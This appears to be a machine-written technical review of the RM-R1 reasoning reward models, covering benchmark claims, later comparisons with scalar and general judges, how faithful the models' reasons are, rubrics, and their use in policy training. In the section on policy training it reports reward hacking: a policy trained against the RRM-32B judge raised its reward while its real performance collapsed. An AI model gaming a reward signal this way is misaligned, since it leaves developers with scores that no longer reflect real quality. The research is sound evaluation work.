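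The claimed gain of "up to 4.9%" is probably a relative gain in the average over all three benchmarks. The best checkpoint averages 81.5 and GPT-4o averages 77.7, a difference of 3.8 points, or 4.9% of GPT-4o's score. If the claim uses this calculation, "up to" is wrong, because the same calculation gives 5.7% over Nemotron and 13.4% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the paper's introduction applies the claim to a 340B model and to Claude models as well.

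The claimed lead seems to have shrunk because the team switched from the most favorable benchmark to an average and compared RM-R1 with more models. The lead over the strongest competing model, INF-ORM, is even smaller, at 2.7 points, or 3.4%.

### RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench

In June 2026, Chen, Jiang and colleagues, a team led from Alibaba, published scores for the 32B DeepSeek-distilled checkpoint on two newer benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. In most of RewardBench 2's 1,865 examples, the reward model must pick the best of four answers, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The separate Ties section has questions with several acceptable answers and tests whether the model rates all of them above the wrong ones. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers, one objectively correct and one wrong, to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

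The table shows how RM-R1 compares with other reward models and with a general model that has no special training as a judge.

| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-distilled 32B | Reasoning | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| RRM-32B | Reasoning | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
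| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | General | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |

RM-R1 trails both 8B scalar models on the newer benchmarks, as well as INF-ORM, which it had reportedly overtaken. However, the protocols differ. Chen, Jiang and colleagues ran RM-R1 on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench themselves but took the scalar models' scores from other publications.

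RewardBench 2 is a poor fit for RM-R1, which learned only to choose between two answers. A scalar model needs no adaptation because it scores each answer separately, but the testers asked RM-R1 to choose among four answers at once and, for Ties, to rate each one from 1 to 10. For another pairwise judge, they handled Ties with a tournament of two-way comparisons, which would have been closer to RM-R1's training. The 71.0 may therefore underestimate what RM-R1 could do with repeated two-way comparisons.

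JudgeBench is a fairer test because it uses pairs. The testers showed the judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. A right verdict scored +1, a wrong one −1, and a tie or unreadable output 0. A pair counted as correct only if the sum was positive, so one right and one wrong verdict wasn't enough. Random guessing would be right both times for only 25% of pairs, so 56.1 is further above chance than it looks. The swap doesn't hurt scalar models, because they give an answer the same score in either position.

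Even so, 56.1 is a weak result for this checkpoint, because JudgeBench covers the subjects where it does best on RM-Bench. With 620 pairs, the margin of error is about four points, far less than the 14-point gap to INF-ORM. We can't tell from the score alone whether RM-R1 changed its verdict when the responses were swapped, failed to spot the mistakes, or ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict.

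Unfinished verdicts can substantially lower a model's score on JudgeBench. Wu and colleagues trained a 4B reasoning judge with reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 55.1, often failing because it gave no definite verdict. When they trained the model to give immediate verdicts before reinforcement learning, it scored 69.4. This result and RRM-32B's score of 76.0 suggest that RM-R1's weakness is not inherent to reasoning reward models.

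A third new benchmark, IF-RewardBench, tests whether a judge can rank answers by how well they follow instructions. It scores judges by Kendall correlation, which is 1 if the judge's ranking matches the reference ranking, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. A 32B RM-R1 checkpoint averages only 0.052, according to figures that Chen, Jiang and colleagues reproduce from the benchmark's paper. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.133, while Google's general model Gemini-3-Flash scores 0.513. RM-R1 and the other specialised reward models in that comparison therefore look like bad choices for judging whether answers follow detailed instructions.

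### Scalar models return to the lead

Skywork-Reward-V2, a later series of scalar reward models, outperforms RM-R1, whose results had suggested that reasoning reward models had overtaken scalar ones. The series comes from the group whose preference data RM-R1 trained on. Its 8-billion-parameter Llama version beats the best RM-R1 checkpoint by 8.9 points on RM-Bench, the benchmark that accounted for RM-R1's entire lead over INF-ORM.

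The Qwen3 version of Skywork is 1.3 points behind RM-R1 on RM-Bench but ahead on the other two original benchmarks. Wu and colleagues give it 93.7 on RewardBench, against 91.4 for the best RM-R1 checkpoint. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives it 81.2 on RMB and labels that column as pairwise, although several of the column's figures match the overall RMB scores in the RM-R1 paper. Skywork's score is higher in either case, since RM-R1's 32B Instruct checkpoint scores 80.0 on the pairwise format and 73.0 overall.

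Data probably explains much of the change. Wu and colleagues put Skywork-Reward-V2's training data at 20 million annotations, produced with human input, while RM-R1 used about 72,000 pairs, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning is useless. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly with an 8B model that can either give an immediate verdict or reason first. Reasoning raised its score from 87.5 to 91.9 on RewardBench, from 80.3 to 88.2 on RM-Bench and from 65.1 to 72.4 on JudgeBench.

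Their full system reasons only when the immediate verdict is uncertain, which cuts token use by 22.5% on average with almost no loss of accuracy. The 8B version scores 92.0 on RewardBench and 87.9 on RM-Bench, beating every RM-R1 checkpoint on both. Even the 4B version scores 84.5 on RM-Bench, slightly above RM-R1's best. Both versions start from Qwen3, a newer series than the Qwen-2.5 models behind RM-R1, so the better starting model may account for part of the gain.

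Scalar models also still need less computing power, since a 32B RM-R1 checkpoint may write thousands of tokens for each pair. Chen and colleagues respond that the policy can write its next batch of answers while the reward model judges the current one. The waiting time is then the longer of the two steps instead of their sum. This can hide the delay when both steps take about the same time, but it doesn't reduce the computing power RM-R1 needs.

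General models have improved too. Qwen3.5-27B, which Alibaba released in February 2026, is smaller than the largest RM-R1 checkpoints and beats the DeepSeek-distilled one on all three benchmarks in the last table. Chen, Jiang and colleagues ran it with extended reasoning switched off. Their system, Skill-RM, gives the same model grading guides and checking tools to consult when needed. Skill-RM averages 86.2 on those benchmarks, slightly higher than the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which averages 85.6.

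Three months later, the Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest average in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, at 76.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was second, at 68.5. The comparison did not include RM-R1, Skill-RM or Skywork's stronger Llama version. Before choosing RM-R1 for its accuracy, it makes sense to test it on your own task against an 8B Skywork model and a recent general model.

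## Whether RM-R1's reasons and verdicts can be relied on

Chen and colleagues claim that people can easily follow RM-R1's reasoning and that the model faithfully applies its own rubric. Their evidence is one case study, the sickle-cell judgment, in which RM-R1 works through all four of its criteria but rejects a real symptom. A model can therefore follow its rubric and still give a false reason. It could also pick an answer first and then write an evaluation to fit it. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often either happens, but later studies have checked the reasons given by RM-R1 and similar models.

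### Why a right verdict can come with a wrong reason

Reinforcement learning rewards RM-R1 only for its verdict. Because RM-R1 chooses between just two answers, a faulty argument can easily lead to the correct verdict. Training then makes the whole judgment more likely, including the faulty argument. This problem is less common in mathematics, where the same kind of reward works well because a faulty derivation rarely produces the correct number.

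A simple calculation shows how common this could be. Suppose that sound reasoning always leads to the right verdict and unsound reasoning is no better than a coin toss. Every wrong verdict then comes from unsound reasoning, and so does an equal number of right ones. If the judge's accuracy is *a*, the share of its right verdicts that rest on unsound reasoning is

(1 − *a*) / *a*

This share is 25% for a judge with 80% accuracy and 54% for one with 65% accuracy.

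### How often RM-R1's reasons match the reference

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each judge's critique with a human one on HelpSteer3, a set of preference pairs whose human annotators explained their choices. For the 7B DeepSeek-distilled RM-R1, 44.24% of right verdicts came with a flawed critique, compared with 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. On mathematics problems, all the models very rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning.

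On HelpSteer3, Gemini is 82% accurate, Claude is 80% accurate, and what appears to be the same RM-R1 checkpoint is 65% accurate. From these accuracies, the coin-toss calculation predicts similar rates (22%, 24% and 54%), so lucky guesses could explain much of the problem.

The measurement depends on how well Gemini compares critiques. Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 hand-labeled examples, and Gemini was right on 45 when it compared only the core arguments. With so few examples, its true accuracy could be from about 81% to 97%. Without the human critique, Gemini judged only 36 of the 49 correctly. The method can also penalize a valid reason that the annotator did not mention. Gemini's own rate may be too low, because it graded itself.

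The 7B DeepSeek-distilled checkpoint is the weakest in the family. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both 32B checkpoints on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, another set of human preferences. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair, then checked whether the judge had identified the same decisive reasons. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that failed this check.

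| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 Instruct 32B | 32.9 | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-distilled 32B | 50.7 | 25.0 | 46.5 |
| RRM-32B | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |

The two RM-R1 checkpoints are almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 75.1% for the Instruct model and 73.2% for the DeepSeek-distilled one. But the Instruct model gives the right verdict for the reference reason on 50.4% of all pairs, compared with 36.1% for the other. This makes it the better choice for anyone who plans to read the explanations. Its prompt may partly explain the gap, since it requires a written evaluation that quotes or paraphrases both answers.

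These reference explanations are less independent than the human critiques. For HelpSteer3, Gemini combined three annotators' comments, but for the other two benchmarks it saw only the correct label and wrote a justification for it. Lai and colleagues checked its grading against human graders on 53 judgments and found good agreement (F1 of 0.90). They acknowledge that a preference can have several valid reasons, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models mostly agree with the reference.

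The percentages depend heavily on the method. On HelpSteer3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is 26.1% in the first study and 12.4% in the second. Comparing judges within one study is more informative. In both studies, RM-R1 gives poor reasons more often than the strongest general models.

### Whether verdict-only training makes reasons worse

Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a finer measure called rationale consistency. They had GPT-5 split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate, concrete reasons. Each judge then listed five reasons of its own, and another model matched the two lists, using each reason at most once. The score for a question is

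total match score / number of human reasons

where a full match counts as 1 and a miss as 0. In one example, a user wanted ads for a product called Tips with a limit of 100 characters. The human explanation contained four points, including that one answer left out the product's name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 found three of the four and scored 75%. The smaller o3-mini chose the same answer but praised its emoji and clear labels, and scored 0%.

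Even the best models average only about 40% on this measure. The choice of matching model makes little difference. Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly identical scores, which makes sense because matching two lists is easier than judging the answers.

Wang and colleagues then trained a judge by rewarding only its verdicts. Its rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on a separate set of creative writing tasks. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

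Lai and colleagues did not measure RM-R1's rationale consistency, but they ran a closer test. They trained Qwen3 judges on RM-R1's data mixture plus HelpSteer3 and rewarded only the verdict. For the 14B judge, the share of right verdicts with mismatched reasons rose on all three benchmarks, including from 40.0% to 46.9% on HelpSteer3. For the 8B judge, it fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose slightly on the other two.

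The Instruct checkpoints went through a distillation stage that may protect the quality of their reasons, and neither experiment included a similar stage. Testing whether distillation has this effect would require taking the same measurements on an Instruct checkpoint before and after each training stage, which none of these studies did.

### Whether the rubrics contain the right criteria

A judge can also choose the wrong criteria before it looks at the answers. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, and in many of them the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. Human experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no checks for each question without seeing the answers. The table shows how accurately general models judged the pairs with no rubric, with their own rubric and with the human one.

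| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The models scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own, so they can apply good criteria much better than they can write them. Sampling more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

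One user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries into MongoDB queries and "handle all the cases". The human rubric required the answer to say that this was unrealistic and to state which cases it covered. The model's rubric instead required particular programming tools and full coverage. This led the judge to prefer an answer that falsely claimed to be complete over one that stated its limits.

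Good criteria don't guarantee a good verdict either. In another case, a judge with a human rubric noted that one answer failed a required check and still chose it for its better explanation. RM-R1 could make the same mistake, because it doesn't use its percentage weights in any calculation and nothing forces it to follow a criterion.

Zhang and colleagues tested the verdicts of the 32B Instruct RM-R1 but did not grade its rubrics. It scored 44.6% overall and 38.9% on chat questions, where it is supposed to write a rubric. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the misleading features often led it to choose the worse answer. The scores are surprisingly low for a model that is good at ignoring differences in style on RM-Bench. However, the selection put judges of this type at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues used faulty reasoning by other judge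 models to find some of the difficult pairs.

On more ordinary questions, a model's own rubric can make its verdicts less accurate. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that Qwen3-8B scored 57.0% on RewardBench 2 without a rubric and 50.6% with its own. Rubric-ARM-8B, which was trained to write and use rubrics, also scored slightly higher without them, at 62.0% against 60.8%. Rubric-RM-4B, a related judge, scored 51.3% with its rubrics, while Qwen3-4B, which had no rubric training, scored 55.8% without a rubric. Rubrics hardly changed the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model.

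Yue and colleagues found that the most common faults in Qwen3-8B's failed judgments were missing criteria (34.2%) and misaligned or overly rigid ones (24.1%). They attribute these faults to the systems writing the rubric from the question alone, so that it may not cover the point on which the two answers differ. RM-R1 reads both answers before it writes its rubric, which should reduce this problem. But this also lets the model choose criteria that favor an answer it already prefers. Zhang and colleagues hid the answers from their experts to prevent this kind of bias.

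The results for these other systems therefore don't show that RM-R1's rubrics are harmful. In Chen and colleagues' own test, training with rubrics raised the RewardBench score by 0.6 points. A direct test would compare the verdicts a finished RM-R1 checkpoint gives when it uses its own rubrics, human rubrics and no rubrics.

### What happens when a policy learns from the verdicts

Chen and colleagues present RM-R1 as a tool for training policies, but they tested the models only on benchmarks and did not train a policy with them. A reward model that scores well on benchmarks does not necessarily train a good policy.

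Lai and colleagues demonstrated this with Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two judges whose scores differ by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following improved only with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B. The policy had apparently learned to get higher rewards from RRM-32B without writing better answers.

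RRM-32B also gives mismatched reasons much more often, which Lai and colleagues argue explains the collapse. Across the judges they tested, the share of verdicts that were right for the reference reason correlated strongly with the trained policy's performance, at 0.95 on HelpSteer3, compared with only 0.37 for accuracy alone.

This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the six other judges with published policy scores, the same calculation gives 0.90 for right verdicts with the right reason and 0.81 for plain accuracy. Six judges, all built on Qwen3, are too few to establish a general rule. The experiment shows that a benchmark can miss a serious fault in a judge, but not how RM-R1 would perform. If mismatched reasons are the cause, the Instruct 32B checkpoint should be safer than the DeepSeek-distilled one, because its rate of mismatched reasons is lower than even Qwen3-14B's.

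### Turning pairwise verdicts into rewards

Methods such as GRPO need a reward for each answer, while RM-R1 only picks the better of two answers. If the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, a knockout tournament finds a winner in seven comparisons, but it gives only a rough ranking of the others because four of them lose their only match. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons and gives each answer a score from zero to seven wins. Comparing every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position, takes 56.

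RM-R1's verdicts may depend heavily on the order in which it sees the two answers. The 32B DeepSeek-distilled checkpoint scored 56.1 on JudgeBench when Chen, Jiang and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders. Binghai Wang and colleagues list a JudgeBench score of 78.8 for the same checkpoint, taken from another paper. If that test used only one order, RM-R1 must often change its verdict when the answers are swapped. Wang and colleagues do not describe the test protocol, so other differences could explain the gap.

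Lai and colleagues avoided the tournament by comparing each new answer with a reference answer that another model had written in advance. The policy received +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise, so eight answers needed only eight judgments. This reward is coarse because two answers that both beat the reference receive the same score, even if one is much better. Once the policy beats the reference every time, the verdicts give it no signal for improving further.

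### How much overlapping the work saves

Chen and colleagues answer the concern about judging time by arguing that judging can overlap with writing the next batch of answers. This works best if the two steps take similar amounts of time. They say this is often so, but it depends on the number of comparisons.

The table gives a simple estimate for eight answers. It assumes that the policy and the judge are the same size, and that every answer and judgment has the same length and takes one unit of time to write.

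| Comparison method | Judgments | Time one after the other | Time with overlap | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed reference | 8 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Knockout | 7 | 15 | 8 | 47% |
| All pairs | 28 | 36 | 28 | 22% |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 64 | 56 | 13% |

The reply works well for a fixed reference or a knockout. Judging all pairs in both orders takes seven times as long as writing the answers, so overlap saves little time. More hardware for the judge would shorten the wait but raise the cost. Overlap also means the policy writes each batch before learning from the previous one.

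Zongqi Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a similar overlap while training a judge whose critiques another model had to grade. Overlap cut the time per training step from 289 to 196 seconds for a 7B judge and from 874 to 766 seconds for a 32B judge. Training on the verdict alone was still faster, at 156 and 655 seconds.

Another way to save is to reason only when an immediate verdict is uncertain, as the system by Wu and colleagues does.

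### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Three of the teams changed the training reward so that a right verdict with a poor explanation gets less. Zongqi Wang and colleagues give a right verdict one point and add a bonus if its critique resembles the human critique. Lai and colleagues give a reward only if both the verdict and the reasons match the reference. Binghai Wang and colleagues multiply the verdict score by the reasons score, so a right verdict gets nothing if none of its reasons match. The table compares each method with a reward for the verdict alone.

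| Team | Judge trained | What the score measures | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zongqi Wang and colleagues | 7B DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | Judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Trained policy's average score | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| Binghai Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Judge's accuracy on JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
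| Binghai Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Trained policy's creative writing score | 62.0 | 69.1 |

The 63.4 in the first row is the average of the seven published benchmark scores. The paper gives this average as 64.8, which would make the gain 3.2 points instead of 1.9.

The reasons improved too. On HelpSteer3, 29.2% of the right verdicts from Lai and colleagues' 14B judge had mismatched reasons, compared with 46.9% after verdict-only training. Binghai Wang and colleagues raised rationale consistency to 37.2%, but only to 25.3% on creative writing, barely above the untrained model. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

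In Lai and colleagues' experiment, training the Qwen3-14B judge on verdicts alone raised the policy score just 0.3 points above the untrained judge's 59.1. For the 8B judge, it lowered the policy score from 58.1 to 57.6. Rewarding the reasons as well raised it to 59.7. Training a judge on verdicts alone could therefore improve the policy little or not at all, even if the judge's benchmark accuracy rises.

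The main obstacle is that most preference data has only labels and lacks the necessary reference explanations. Zongqi Wang and colleagues trained a second model on the human critiques in HelpSteer3 to predict the bonus for other data. They had to keep updating it during training because its predictions became less accurate as the judge's writing changed. Lai and colleagues had Gemini write the missing explanations, which is cheaper than hiring people but passes on Gemini's mistakes.

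Yue and colleagues address poor rubrics without retraining the judge. Their method, Eval-Skill, uses 100 example cases from a subject area to write one reusable guide for judging answers in that area. The guide contains a procedure for comparing answers and usually some principles for particular situations. A strong model drafts several versions, and the method keeps the one that works best on the examples. Eval-Skill raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 from 57.0% to 70.5%, while rubrics written for each question had lowered it. The guides work less well for judges that follow instructions poorly, including RRM-7B, a smaller relative of RRM-32B, so a developer should test a guide on RM-R1 before relying on it.
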